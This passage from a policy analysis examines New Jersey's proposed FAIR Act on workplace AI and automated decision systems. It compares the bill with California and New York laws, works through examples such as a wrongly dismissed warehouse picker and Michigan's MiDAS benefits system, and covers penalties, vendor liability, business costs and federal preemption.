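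Earlier drafts were stricter. In March 2026 the bill required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever an employer used software's output to assist in such a decision, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It also prohibited employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input. A later version kept the ban on ratings, according to another California Legislature analysis, but neither it nor the independent investigation is in the law. SB 7 was weakened in a similar way. One version would have prohibited employers from relying primarily on software for discipline and dismissal, according to the California State Assembly, but a later analysis by the California Legislature shows a ban only on sole reliance. New Jersey legislators could similarly weaken the FAIR Act by changing the word "determinatively".

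New Jersey's word does not mean quite the same as "primarily". Suppose interviews count for 70% of a promotion decision and a software score for 30%. If two candidates tie on the interviews, the score decides between them. The employer relied primarily on the interviews, but a literal reading of section 9 could still prohibit the promotion because the score determined who got the job. A score can also be the main reason for a dismissal without being decisive, if the other evidence would have justified the dismissal anyway. The committee could prevent many disputes by adding examples like these to the bill and stating whether each is allowed.

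SB 947 bars employers from using software to break employment or civil rights laws, to infer an employee's protected status, or to act against workers for exercising their legal rights. But its rules on human review cover only discipline and dismissal, so nobody would have to look at the 900 applications that a filter rejects. Section 9 of New Jersey's bill covers any employment decision. California also lets a union contract waive the law's protections if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management another way. Gelman notes that New Jersey's bill would void any waiver. That protects workers from signing away their rights in a job offer, but it could also prevent a union from negotiating a review process that suits its members better.

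California's rule on proof is worth copying. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated decision system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The employer has the time records and the reviewers' notes, so it is better placed to explain what happened. But the clause is untidily drafted. It refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although amendments shown in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) replaced "disciplinary, termination, or deactivation" with "disciplinary or termination" in the bill's summary. An employer might therefore argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses someone for a non-disciplinary reason.

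### Notice, data and appeal

A worker cannot challenge a decision without knowing that software contributed to it. Section 6 of the New Jersey bill would require employers to give workers and their union 60 days' written notice before using a monitoring tool or automated decision system. Section 8 would let workers see the data and appeal an adverse decision to a human reviewer.

Newsom said he vetoed SB 7 because it required notice before use. For each quota that a system set or measured, the employer would have had to state the number of tasks, the possible penalties and whether the quota might change, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. SB 947 dropped notice before use and kept a notice after the decision. On the day an employer disciplines or dismisses someone, it must tell them in plain language that it relied primarily on software and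 that a human corroborated the output. It must also name a person to contact and tell them about their right to a description of their data and their protection from retaliation.

Sixty days' notice gives a union time to ask how the system works and point out what its designers missed. If the conveyor stops twice a week, for example, a picker can say so before the software counts any stoppage as idle time. But by the time the employer dismisses someone, that notice may be three years old, and a worker hired last month may never have received it. The public summaries of the bill include no requirement for notice at the time of the decision. If the bill itself has none, New Jersey could add California's requirement with little extra work for employers, since they have to write to the worker anyway.

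Sixty days could also be too long. A hospital that discovers an intruder in its network may need new monitoring software that night. An exception for emergencies, with notice as soon as possible afterward, would solve this. For routine updates, as with assessments, a lighter rule would be enough, such as requiring new notice only when an update changes what the system measures or how it scores people.

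How useful the right to see data is depends on which data the employer has to hand over. California first proposed giving workers a copy of the most recent 12 months of their own data, then replaced the copy with a "description", which must be meaningful and objective. An employer's lawyer might be satisfied with telling the warehouse worker "you averaged 90 items an hour against a requirement of 100", but that leaves out the one fact he needs, which the log of every scan would show. Full logs can be long. They can also reveal information about colleagues or customers, so California requires employers to anonymize other people's information. New Jersey could do the same and still give workers the log.

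How useful the appeal is depends on the bill's wording. The reviewer who approved the dismissal might also hear the appeal, which would make it nearly useless, and there may be no deadline. New Jersey also lets private employers dismiss people for almost any lawful reason, unless a contract promises more protection. A worker could win an appeal against a faulty score and then lose the job in a restructuring, though a court would find the timing suspicious.

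### One worker's appeal

Suppose the bill becomes law, and the warehouse buys software that recommends dismissal after a third warning. The company notifies its pickers and their union on March 1 and starts using the software on April 30. One picker gets two warnings in May, and both are fair. On June 10 the conveyor jams for 42 minutes, he picks 630 items that day, and the software drafts a third warning and a dismissal letter.

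His manager now has to review the case. If she checks the maintenance record, she will see the jam and reject the warning. But she has 30 letters to deal with before lunch, so she signs them all, and he loses his job on June 12.

He asks for his data. The log shows no scans between 10:14 and 10:56. Excluding that gap, he worked for six hours and 18 minutes, and 630 items in that time is exactly the required 100 an hour. He appeals, enclosing the log and a note from a colleague who was at the same conveyor. A different reviewer confirms the jam with the maintenance team, overrules the software and withdraws the third warning. He gets his job back, though the first two warnings remain.

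The appeal would be weaker if the company kept no maintenance records and the colleague was afraid to write the note. The reviewer would then have only a gap in a log and the worker's explanation for it. The manager might also say that the worker's attitude had been a factor, and the parties would argue about whether the score was determinative. If the appeal failed, the worker could sue under the bill's separate provisions. In California, he would have received a notice and the name of someone to call along with his dismissal letter, but SB 947 gives him no right to an appeal.

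The available accounts of the bill also do not mention whether an employer must keep paying a worker while a reviewer considers an appeal. If the employer did not, a worker earning $20 an hour for a 35-hour week would lose $2,100 in wages during a three-week appeal.

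## Public employers and public benefits

Government uses software both as an employer and as the body that decides who gets unemployment benefits, food assistance and other public services. The FAIR Act has rules for both roles, and some go well beyond what it would require of private companies.

One reason to treat government differently is that people who claim unemployment benefits cannot switch to a competing agency if the software treats them badly, the way a shopper can switch stores. Another is that New Jersey legislators can change the rules for bargaining between public employers and unions, because federal labor law excludes public employers and state law governs that bargaining instead.

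### Bargaining over automation

According to Gelman, sections 11 through 13 would make a public employer's use of AI a mandatory subject of bargaining when that use is likely to reduce employment. The law requires an employer to negotiate in good faith before changing anything that is a mandatory subject, but the employer does not have to accept what the union wants. The union could propose alternatives, such as moving staff to vacant jobs, and would have some power to delay the change.

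At present, a public employer could probably refuse to negotiate over such a decision. New Jersey uses a three-part test from the state Supreme Court's *In Re IFPTE Local 195* (1982) to separate negotiable subjects from decisions reserved for management. The subject must "intimately and directly" affect employees' work and welfare, no statute or regulation may already have settled it, and negotiating over it must not significantly interfere with the employer's right to determine government policy. A subject that fails any part is not negotiable, as the New Jersey School Boards Association (2016) explains in a guide to negotiations. The state's Public Employment Relations Commission applies the test when a dispute arises.

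Suppose a county wants to use software to read benefit applications and expects to need fewer clerks. Losing a job clearly affects a clerk's welfare, and no statute settles the question, so the union would pass the first two parts of the test. It would probably lose on the third, because staff size and the way an office processes applications are largely matters of how to run the government.

The 1982 case dealt with an issue similar to automation. Riker Danzig's *Scope of Negotiations in Public Employment* recounts that one of the questions was whether a union contract could limit the state's use of outside contractors. The court left the decision to subcontract with management, but it let the state promise to discuss subcontracting that would cause layoffs and was done for purely fiscal reasons. The court reasoned, in a passage that the New Jersey Public Employment Relations Commission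 later quoted, that the public "would clearly benefit from suggestions by public employees" on economy and efficiency. A union today might win a similar promise about software in its contract. The bill would give every public-sector union more than that, even if its contract contained no such promise.

The third part of the test is a question of degree, and its results can be hard to predict. The commission ruled against several municipalities that had cut jobs and hours without negotiating, but the New Jersey Supreme Court sided with them in 2015, relying partly on an emergency regulation from the fiscal crisis. A year later the court ruled for teachers whose school board had imposed unpaid days off, calling pay and working hours "quintessential" terms of employment that it expects employers to negotiate. A statute that specifically covers AI would avoid some of this litigation.

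The rule would also cause new disputes about which deployments it covers. Gelman's description would include software that lets a department of 400 manage with 399 people. Brodner describes the rule as applying to technology likely to cause "significant job losses", which might exclude such software. Likelihood should be easier to judge here than with quotas, because agencies usually have to justify what they buy. If a county justifies a purchase in a memo by saying it will save three salaries, it can hardly tell the union that job losses are unlikely. To avoid this problem, a county might leave the estimate out of the memo.

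Bargaining is less useful if it starts after the employer has signed a five-year contract with a vendor. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the civil service law* (2026) would require public employers to notify people when they intend to start buying AI. The FAIR Act would require 60 days' notice before employers use AI, but they may already have paid for the software when they give that notice.

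### Severance and retraining

Bargaining can end without any protection for staff, so the bill also sets a minimum. Displaced public employees would get at least one year of severance and health coverage, or two years if they had worked for their employer for five years or more.

If a year of severance means a year's full salary, an employee earning $60,000 would receive $60,000 after four years of service or $120,000 after six. The employee would also keep health coverage for one year in the first case and two years in the second. If coverage cost the employer $25,000 a year, the full packages would cost $85,000 and $170,000.

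Suppose software that can replace either employee costs $20,000 a year. The employer would save $65,000 a year in salary and health coverage. It would recover the cost of the first package in about 16 months and the second in about 31 months. Software that works well for a decade would still save a lot of money. The rule would mainly discourage projects with small or doubtful savings.

The jump in the payment at five years of service is a weakness because it gives public employers an incentive to lay people off just before then. Laying off an employee a month before the fifth anniversary would cost $85,000 less than doing so a month after. Seniority rules restrict whom a public employer can lay off, but they don't stop it from choosing the date. A payment that rose a little with each year of service would remove most of the incentive.

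FAIR Act NJ also says the bill ensures that displaced public workers are "offered retraining", which Gelman's summary does not mention. Retraining could conflict with severance. If the county retrains a clerk and gives her a new job at the same pay, few taxpayers would want to pay her $120,000 in severance as well. The bill could limit severance to people for whom the employer has no comparable job, which would give employers a strong reason to retrain.

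### Deciding whether AI displaced someone

An employer could avoid severance by blaming a job loss on something other than AI. Suppose a county has 12 clerks who process applications. It installs AI software in January, and in July its budget shrinks and it lays off three of the clerks. The union says the software caused the layoffs, but the county attributes them to the budget.

The office's workload can help show whether the software or the budget explains the job cuts. Without the software, nine clerks would process 450 applications a day. If the nine remaining clerks still process 600, the software is doing the work of the other three, and the county probably could not have cut those jobs without it. If they process only 450 and the backlog is growing, the budget is the better explanation.

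The legal standard for causation would matter as much as the figures. If AI had to be the only cause of a layoff, any budget cut would defeat a claim. If a small contribution were enough, an agency that had bought a chatbot might owe two years' severance after recession layoffs. Another bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 5316* (2026), would create a five-year "Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act" and has its own definition of an "AI-displaced worker", which also depends on causation. For the FAIR Act, lawmakers could make the test whether the employer would have cut the job without the software, and put the burden of proof on the employer, as California does in disciplinary cases.

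If a clerk retires and the county leaves her position empty because the software does her work, nobody has lost a job, so nobody can claim severance. The duty to bargain could still apply, because the county employs one person fewer. A department of 40 that lost two people a year this way would shrink to 30 in five years without a layoff. That is much better for existing staff than dismissal, but it doesn't help people who hoped to apply for those jobs.

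### Taxpayers and delay

Supporters can argue that clerks who process claims every day will notice flaws that do not show up in a vendor's demonstration. The clerks may also speak more openly about how to automate their work if automation will not leave them without an income. Severance makes the agency bear some of the cost of a job loss, which would otherwise fall mostly on the employee.

Taxpayers would have to pay for both the software and the person it replaced. For every 100 displaced employees earning $60,000 a year, half of them with at least five years' service, severance would cost $9 million. Health coverage at $25,000 a year per person would add $3.75 million. Estimating the fiscal effect of the whole bill would require forecasting how many jobs agencies will automate and how much they will save, and both numbers are very uncertain.

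If the bill's definition of a public employer includes local governments, they would have less room in their budgets for such costs. New Jersey generally limits the annual growth of a town's property tax levy to 2%, with some exceptions. A town that raises $10 million could raise up to $200,000 more the next year under that limit, and severance for the two employees above would use $180,000 of the increase.

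The state constitution also restricts unfunded mandates, duties the state imposes on towns, counties and school boards without paying for them. A town might challenge the severance rule on that ground. The state could reply that the town doesn't have to replace its staff. Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by providing money. They could also avoid it by holding a public hearing with a fiscal analysis and passing the bill with three-quarters of all members in each house, which is 60 votes in the Assembly and 30 in the Senate, far more than an ordinary bill needs.

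Delay can also hurt the public. An agency with a backlog may want software to get people their benefits sooner, and each month of negotiation keeps them waiting. But as Gelman describes it, the duty to bargain depends on likely job losses, so the agency could make a binding promise to keep its staff and then argue that it had no duty to negotiate.

Critics may object that voters elect officials to make these decisions, and that a union should not share in them. The third part of the Local 195 test reflects that concern. The New Jersey Legislature took a more favorable view of bargaining in the *Responsible Collective Negotiations Act*, declaring that elected officials should have "broad authority to negotiate over the terms of employment". Voters can still hold an official responsible for signing a union contract.

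### New York's LOADinG Act

New York has tried to prohibit this kind of job loss instead of putting a price on it. In December 2024, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government). CSEA's *This Year in Albany 2025* (2025), a report by a public employees' union, describes the act as protecting staff of state agencies and public authorities from being displaced by AI.

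A second bill, S7599, extended the protection to local governments, school districts and the state university. CSEA writes that the bill covers layoffs, terminations and cuts in hours or salary, and requires employers to report the AI systems they use. PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Relates to automated decision-making by government agencies*, lists it as having become law.

If software could do all of a clerk's work, a New Jersey county could bargain, pay severance and let her go, while a New York county would have to keep her, presumably in another role. New York's rule also protects against partial losses. If a county used software to cut the hours of a clerk who earns $60,000 from 35 a week to 20, she would lose about $25,700 a year. In New Jersey she might get no severance, because she would still have a job. But an employer in either state can say that a tight budget caused a layoff, and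 a clerk who could not disprove it would lose her job without severance.

So far, the Act's history offers more evidence of political support than of results. Legislators amended the state's technology law again in February 2025 and passed the extension later that year. The New York State AFL-CIO (2025) stated in a memo supporting the extension that governments often use AI "without any oversight and without end user knowledge". Although written to win votes, the memo suggests that unions did not think the first law had solved the problem. An early version of the extension, published by the New York State Senate, had sections on disclosure, impact assessments and reports to the governor and legislature.

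Agencies may be shrinking through retirements, so a low number of AI-related layoffs would not prove that the ban works. Researchers would need to compare staffing in agencies that adopted AI with staffing in similar agencies that did not. The reports that New York's employers must now make could help identify the two groups.

### Automated decisions about benefits

Governments already use AI in decisions about eligibility for public benefits, according to the New York memo. Brodner reports that the FAIR Act would give people affected by such decisions protections "similar" to those for workers, which include human oversight and a right to challenge the result.

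Like job applicants, benefit claimants have no union to study a 60-day notice for them. They need each decision to come with an explanation of which facts the software used and how to object. Many claimants already have a right to a hearing under the US Constitution or the rules of a federal program. The bill could add the most by making sure the software can be examined at that hearing.

Michigan's unemployment agency is a well-documented example of what can go wrong. In October 2013 it began using a system called MiDAS, which compared claims with employers' wage records and made findings of fraud, many without human involvement. One of its methods was to spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter.

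Suppose a carpenter earned $1,300 a week for six weeks, lost the job, and truthfully reported no earnings for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. His employer reported paying him $7,800 for the quarter. Spread evenly over 13 weeks, that is $600 a week, so he appears to have hidden $600 in each week that he collected benefits. The arithmetic is correct, but the average ignores the fact that he earned all the money before he lost the job.

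The agency sent its questions to claimants' online accounts, where people who had stopped claiming had little reason to look. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* alleged, in a federal appeals court's 2019 summary, that the agency automatically found fraud if someone did not answer within ten days. It could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times their value. If the carpenter had received $300 a week for seven weeks, he would owe $2,100 plus a penalty of $8,400, before interest. Michigan collected such debts by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages.

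The state later reviewed the findings. It determined that 85% of the about 40,000 findings the system made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the about 22,600 in which staff took some part. The cases may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole improvement. Even so, staff who wrongly accuse people almost half the time are not providing the "meaningful" oversight that Brodner describes. Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

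The carpenter would first need to see the calculation to clear his name. If the agency wrote only that he had "unreported earnings," he might not realize that it had averaged his wages or that his weekly pay stubs could prove him right. The person hearing the appeal would need the power to reject the averaging method, because rechecking the division would only confirm the $600. The carpenter would also need extra time to appeal if the notice had gone to an account he no longer opened, and the agency would have to stop collecting the debt in the meantime.

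Winning his appeal would correct only his own case, although the same formula had caused errors in many others. The FAIR Act could require an agency that discovers such an error to search its records for everyone else affected and repay them without waiting for each person to appeal.

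## Penalties, lawsuits and the cost to business

Prosecutors, the state labor commissioner and workers could all take action against an employer that violated the FAIR Act. The fines could be many times higher than those in California's recent bills on AI at work, so employers have a strong reason to fight this part of the bill.

### Fines from the state

According to Gelman, section 18 would make a knowing and willful violation a *disorderly persons offense*, New Jersey's term for a minor criminal offense. A municipal judge usually hears such cases without a jury, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The fine for a first violation would be $1,000 to $5,000 for each affected employee. New Jersey generally allows up to six months in jail for a disorderly persons offense, but Gelman mentions only fines for this one.

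Most honest mistakes would not be crimes. Suppose a technician's company phone reports its location all evening because the vendor left tracking on by default and nobody at the company noticed. The company has not knowingly monitored anyone off duty, but it would be doing so if the technician complained and a manager left the tracking on. The outcome is less clear if the manager knew about the tracking but not about the law. Ignorance of the law is usually no defense, but courts sometimes read "willful" to mean that the person knew the conduct was illegal.

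The labor commissioner could also impose administrative penalties without a criminal conviction. These penalties suit routine violations, such as an assessment missing from the public registry, because an inspector can confirm such violations from records alone.

Committees may remove the FAIR Act's criminal penalty. The Senate amended S-2389, an unrelated labor bill, to remove criminal penalties that could have sent business owners to jail, according to the New Jersey Business and Industry Association (NJBIA). The association still opposed that bill, so removing the criminal penalty from the FAIR Act might win over few employers.

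### What a worker could win in court

In a lawsuit under section 19, the bill's private right of action, a court could order *reinstatement* (giving the worker the job back) and *back pay* (the wages lost in the meantime). It could add *liquidated damages* of up to 200%, presumably of the back pay. A law or contract sets these damages by formula, so the worker would not have to prove further losses, such as late fees on rent.

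The employer could also have to pay the worker's attorney. In the earlier warehouse example, the worker lost $2,100 in wages during a three-week wait for an appeal. Even with the maximum liquidated damages of $4,200, he could win only $6,300, and few lawyers would take a case for a share of that.

*Punitive damages* punish especially bad conduct. New Jersey generally requires clear and convincing evidence of malice or willful disregard for others, and limits the award to five times the worker's compensatory damages or $350,000, whichever is greater. For a worker who lost $20,000, five times the loss is $100,000, so the limit would be $350,000 unless the FAIR Act sets its own.

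The court could also impose civil fines of up to $10,000 per person for a first violation. New Jersey's whistleblower law has a first-violation fine of the same size, and that money goes to the state treasury. If the FAIR Act works the same way, the fine would punish the employer, but the worker would not receive it. If workers kept the money, even someone who had lost no pay might have a reason to sue.

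One worker could also bring a *representative action* on behalf of others in the same position. This suits disputes over software, because a program usually treats everyone alike and each person may have lost too little to sue alone. A 2023 Massachusetts bill also gave workers a right to sue, according to the Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Regulating AI in the Workplace*.

### An example with 40 workers

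Suppose a company knowingly uses software to monitor 40 workers without the required assessment or notice, and dismisses one of them because of a low score. That worker loses $20,000 in pay before finding another job.

| Remedy | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fines | 40 × $1,000 to $5,000 | $40,000 to $200,000 |
| Civil fines | 40 × up to $10,000 | up to $400,000 |
| Back pay | one worker's lost wages | $20,000 |
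| Liquidated damages | up to 200% of $20,000 | up to $40,000 |

The maximum total is $660,000, excluding any administrative penalties, punitive damages or attorney's fees. The dismissed worker would receive up to $60,000 of that, or more if workers keep the civil fines.

Gelman's account suggests that an employer could owe all of these amounts, because the criminal fines and the workers' remedies are in separate sections and he does not describe any of them as alternatives, but only the bill's wording can settle this. An employer would argue that a criminal fine and a civil fine for the same 40 workers punish it twice. A court might also refuse to award both liquidated and punitive damages if it saw both as punishment for the same act. Lawmakers could prevent the dispute by stating that the remedies are cumulative or by telling judges to take earlier penalties into account.

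If the company had been careless instead, it would not have committed a crime, and if it had also dismissed nobody, it would owe no back pay. The civil fines could still be anything from a token sum to $400,000, and an employer would have little idea in advance how much a judge would impose.

The way the bill counts people could matter even more in hiring. Gelman describes the criminal fine as "per affected employee" and the civil fine as "per person". If a filter illegally rejected 900 applicants, the civil fines could reach $9 million, but the criminal fine might be zero because none of the applicants is an employee.

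### How the amounts compare with other laws

New Jersey's wage law, which the Legislature strengthened in 2019, already allows liquidated damages of up to 200%. A worker whose employer withheld $20,000 in wages can recover that amount plus up to $40,000 more, for a maximum of $60,000, the same total as in the example.

The wage law is more forgiving of mistakes, though. An employer can avoid the liquidated damages for a first violation by showing that it made an inadvertent error in good faith, admitting the violation and paying what it owes within 30 days. Gelman describes no such exception in the FAIR Act, and it would be harder to write one. Unpaid wages are a definite sum, but when an employer has dismissed someone after a faulty review, the parties may disagree about whether a proper review would have saved the job.

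The FAIR Act's civil fines look very large next to those in other bills on workplace AI. California's AB 1883, a ban on tools that infer workers' emotions, passed the legislature in August 2026 with a civil penalty of up to $500 per violation and provisions for private lawsuits and punitive damages (Gelman, 2026, *Your Brain Clocks In*). California's vetoed SB 7 would have set the fine at $500 per violation and left enforcement to the state's labor commissioner (StateScoop, 2025). An earlier New Jersey bill on hiring software had fines of $500 to $1,500 for failing to tell candidates about the software (StateScoop, *New Jersey lawmakers mull restrictions on AI in hiring software*).

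With one violation for each of 40 workers, the California fines would total at most $20,000 and the older New Jersey fines between $20,000 and $60,000. But these fines are charged per violation, so if each day of illegal monitoring counted separately, 40 workers over 20 working days would make 800 violations. At $500 each, the fines would total $400,000, the same as the FAIR Act's maximum.

Low fines may also fail to change what companies do. If an assessment cost $30,000 and the fine for skipping it were $20,000, an employer would save money by breaking the law even if it were certain to get caught. If the maximum fine were $400,000 and judges always imposed it, a 10% chance of getting caught would make the expected fine $40,000, more than the assessment costs. If judges usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would be $4,000.

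### Waivers and settlements

Section 17 would void any waiver of the bill's rights. Read literally, this could make disputes harder to settle. A company that pays a worker $30,000 to drop a claim wants a promise that the worker will not sue over it again, and that promise is a waiver. If courts would not enforce it, the company would have less reason to pay. Severance agreements would have the same problem, since they usually include a release of claims. Lawmakers could let a worker give up a claim over something that has already happened, perhaps after seeing a lawyer, while voiding any waiver of future rights.

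Many employers also require staff to resolve disputes individually in private arbitration, which would prevent representative actions. Section 17 might void those agreements under state law, but federal law strongly protects arbitration.

### Whether vendors should share the liability

Section 20 would make vendors jointly liable with the employers that use their tools, so the dismissed worker in the example could probably collect from either. Section 5 would do the same for data losses. For claims under the bill, section 20 would also settle whether a software company can be liable for its customers' hiring decisions, a point Derek Mobley's lawyers had to argue in the Workday case.

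Vendors can argue that they do not control how customers use their products. Suppose a vendor sells scheduling software with a written warning not to use it for discipline, and a warehouse uses it to dismiss people anyway. Making the vendor pay seems unfair, and it could hardly have prevented the dismissals without watching its customers closely. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has an even stronger argument, because it may not know that an employer is using the chatbot to rank résumés.

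But vendors choose the default settings, decide whether the software can record a conveyor stoppage, and know how the score works, which the employer often does not. A vendor that advertises automatic dismissal letters should expect customers to send them. The bill could limit vendors' liability to product defects and to uses they promoted or should have expected. To keep suing simple for workers, the employer could remain liable for everything and recover the vendor's share afterward.

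Vendors may use contracts to shift much of the cost to their customers. A large vendor could require its customers to reimburse it for any judgment, and a restaurant with 15 employees would have little power to refuse. Section 17 probably would not help the restaurant, since it protects rights under the bill and a reimbursement clause only divides a cost between two companies.

### Costs for small employers

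Besides the business testimony on A-4981 that Brodner reports, business groups have objected to other AI proposals, and several of those objections apply to the FAIR Act.

At an October 2026 hearing on three AI bills other than the FAIR Act, Jack Ramirez, a research analyst at the New Jersey Business and Industry Association, said that the costs would be "detrimental" to small and medium-sized AI companies (Seewald, 2026, *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models*). Those bills cover matters such as labels on AI-generated content and disclosures by AI developers, so his testimony was about companies that make AI, not ordinary employers.

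Small employers would have a similar problem with the FAIR Act, because much of the work in an assessment is the same however many people the software monitors. If an assessment cost $30,000, an invented figure, a firm with 20 workers would pay $1,500 per worker and a firm with 2,000 workers would pay $15.

The European Commission's 2021 estimates for its own AI law are a rough guide to costs. For a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. It expected staff time for human oversight to cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year, which over five years comes to well over twice the other two costs combined. The Commission was forecasting the costs of its own proposal, and the EU rules differ from New Jersey's, but the estimates suggest that employers may spend more on the reviewers that section 9 requires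 than on the assessment.

Neither Gelman nor Brodner mentions an exemption for small employers, but only the bill's text can confirm that there is none. Similar bills elsewhere often have no exemption. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 7767* (2026), for example, sets no minimum number of workers in its definition of an employer.

A full exemption for small firms would be hard to defend, because losing a job to a faulty score harms a worker just as much at a small firm as at a large one. If the limit were 50 employees, an exemption would also discourage a company with 49 from hiring another. Lawmakers could instead apply the bans to all employers and make the assessment cheaper for small firms. If 300 customers of one product shared a $30,000 assessment, each would pay $100, plus the cost of a short check of how the product works at its own site. The local check would still matter because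 combined results can hide discrimination at a single employer.

At a joint hearing of the Senate's labor and higher education committees on AI and work, NJBIA testified that nearly 90% of AI-related job postings come from 1% of firms, and that smaller businesses must not fall further behind. This gives the association another argument for keeping costs low, because an assessment that only large companies could afford would widen the gap.

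### Whether the bill would catch ordinary software

In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that broad definitions in a set of New York City bills could cover routine business software. New Jersey businesses have a similar worry about the definition of AI in other legislation. NJBIA says that definition could technically cover appointment reminders and anti-fraud phone calls that use a recorded or computer-generated voice.

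Unions want a broad definition of the software covered because a narrow one, like that in New York City's hiring law, lets employers escape liability by claiming that the rules don't cover their system. To prevent this, similar state bills cover software that assists human decisions as well as software that replaces them, according to Tech Policy Press.

The New York State Senate's *S. 7623--B* deals with the problem partly by naming ordinary tools, such as spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, which it appears to exclude. A list like this would reassure employers, but it cannot depend only on the type of program, because a spreadsheet can divide 630 items by seven hours, rank the pickers and mark the lowest in red, which is all that the warehouse software does. A spam filter, by contrast, can in effect reject an applicant by sending the application to the junk folder, but nobody would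 want an independent assessment of every spam filter in the state.

A better test would be what the employer uses the result for. A spreadsheet that ranks people for dismissal would be covered, but one that adds up overtime would be exempt. So would a spam filter, because nobody uses it to judge applicants. Employers would have to exercise some judgment, but most of them know whether they are using a number to decide whom to dismiss.

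Tomkowitz also argues that governments should publish clear standards before they enforce them. The FAIR Act's 18-month delay would give New Jersey's labor department time to explain what an assessment must contain. If the department finished late, employers could face fines of up to $10,000 per person under requirements it had not yet explained. The bill could delay the fines for missing assessments until some months after the rules are published, while simpler bans, such as the one on off-duty monitoring, take effect on time.

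### Lawsuits over technical faults

Employers also fear lawsuits over mistakes that harmed nobody. Suppose a company notifies its 40 workers of a new time clock 58 days before using it, two days short of the required 60. The civil fines could in theory reach a maximum of $400,000, though a judge could impose far less. A company that cannot predict the fine and may have to pay the other side's lawyers has a strong reason to settle even a weak case.

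Illinois already has a biometric privacy law that lets people sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, and many of the cases concern time clocks that scan workers' fingerprints. The state's highest court ruled in 2019 that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, and in 2023 that every scan could count as a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers, or roughly $1.8 million each. Illinois legislators changed the law in 2024 so that each person could recover damages only once.

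The FAIR Act sets fines per person instead of per scan, which should keep them from growing in the same way. The late notice would still be a problem. New Jersey could borrow from its own wage law and give employers 30 days to correct a first mistake made in good faith, as long as nobody lost pay or a job because of it.

Supporters have reason to oppose a rule that every worker must prove harm before suing. A notice that arrives two days late does little harm, but workers who never receive one cannot find out whether the software has harmed them. Leaving enforcement to an agency is also risky, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law showed.

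CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, made another argument about earlier New Jersey bills, that discrimination is illegal whether a person or a tool commits it. That is true, so an employer whose software inferred an applicant's race could face claims under two laws for the same act. But the objection applies to only part of the FAIR Act, because the Law Against Discrimination does not stop an employer from punishing everyone equally for missing a secret quota.

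### Whether employers would leave or avoid useful tools

New Jersey already has a poor reputation with business. *Business groups to lawmakers* (Knapp and DeJesus, 2026) describes an October 2026 hearing on the state's business climate, which was not about the FAIR Act. At the hearing, the head of the New Jersey Chamber of Commerce cited a CNBC ranking that put the state 50th for business friendliness. Other speakers complained about slow permits, taxes and regulation. Michele Siekerka, who leads the New Jersey Business and Industry Association, said business needs "predictability and certainty".

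A bill that allows a fine of anywhere from zero to $400,000 offers little of either. Its effect on where companies locate is much harder to judge. A warehouse that makes same-day deliveries to New Jersey homes has to stay nearby, while a call center can move to North Carolina. Other costs may matter more. The state charges corporations with more than $10 million in taxable income an extra 2.5% tax, so a corporation with $20 million pays an extra $500,000 a year. The hypothetical $30,000 assessment is small by comparison, although a company already thinking of leaving might count it as one more reason to go.

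NJBIA warned the two Senate committees in testimony that "overly restrictive policies" would put the state at a disadvantage. It cited Morgan Stanley research in which US companies reported a 2% net gain in jobs from AI over 12 months. It also cited research, summarized by the Brookings Institution, in which companies that invested in AI had 20% higher sales growth over a decade and hired in proportion. Companies that were already growing may have had more money to invest in AI, so the second finding does not prove that AI caused the growth. Neither figure shows how rules on monitoring and dismissal would affect jobs, because a company can adopt AI for design, sales or accounting without scoring its workers.

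Vendors might avoid New Jersey even if employers do not. Seewald reports that Ramirez, testifying in October on the other three bills, warned that companies might withhold some AI products from the state to avoid the cost of complying with its rules. Joint liability could lead a small vendor with few customers in New Jersey to do the same. Larger vendors would probably adapt their products, particularly if other states adopted similar rules. Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy, who sponsors the three bills, argued at the same hearing that companies will take "stronger measures" once liability threatens their profits. The same reasoning supports section 20, because a vendor that might have to pay for a wrongful dismissal has a reason to make its software account for problems such as a jammed conveyor.

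The bill could still discourage tools that help workers. A builder with 12 employees might want wristbands that warn of unsafe movements. Similar devices reduced risks in some of the studies GAO reviewed. Because the wristbands collect data on workers, the builder would probably need an assessment and 60 days' notice, and might decide against them. Lawmakers could offer a shorter, cheaper assessment for tools that only warn of danger, on condition that the employer never uses the data to rank or discipline anyone.

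## Whether federal law could override the bill

If New Jersey enacts the FAIR Act, employers, vendors or the federal government could ask a court to block parts of it. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it or enters a field reserved to it, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and a federal agency can do so by regulation if Congress gave it that power. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but an order alone does not normally repeal a state law or excuse an employer from obeying one.

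Congress has not passed a law on AI in the workplace. For now, older federal laws on unions and arbitration could override more of the bill than any federal action on AI.

### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Trump argued that 50 different sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. To succeed, its lawyers would have to persuade a judge that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is unlawful for some other reason.

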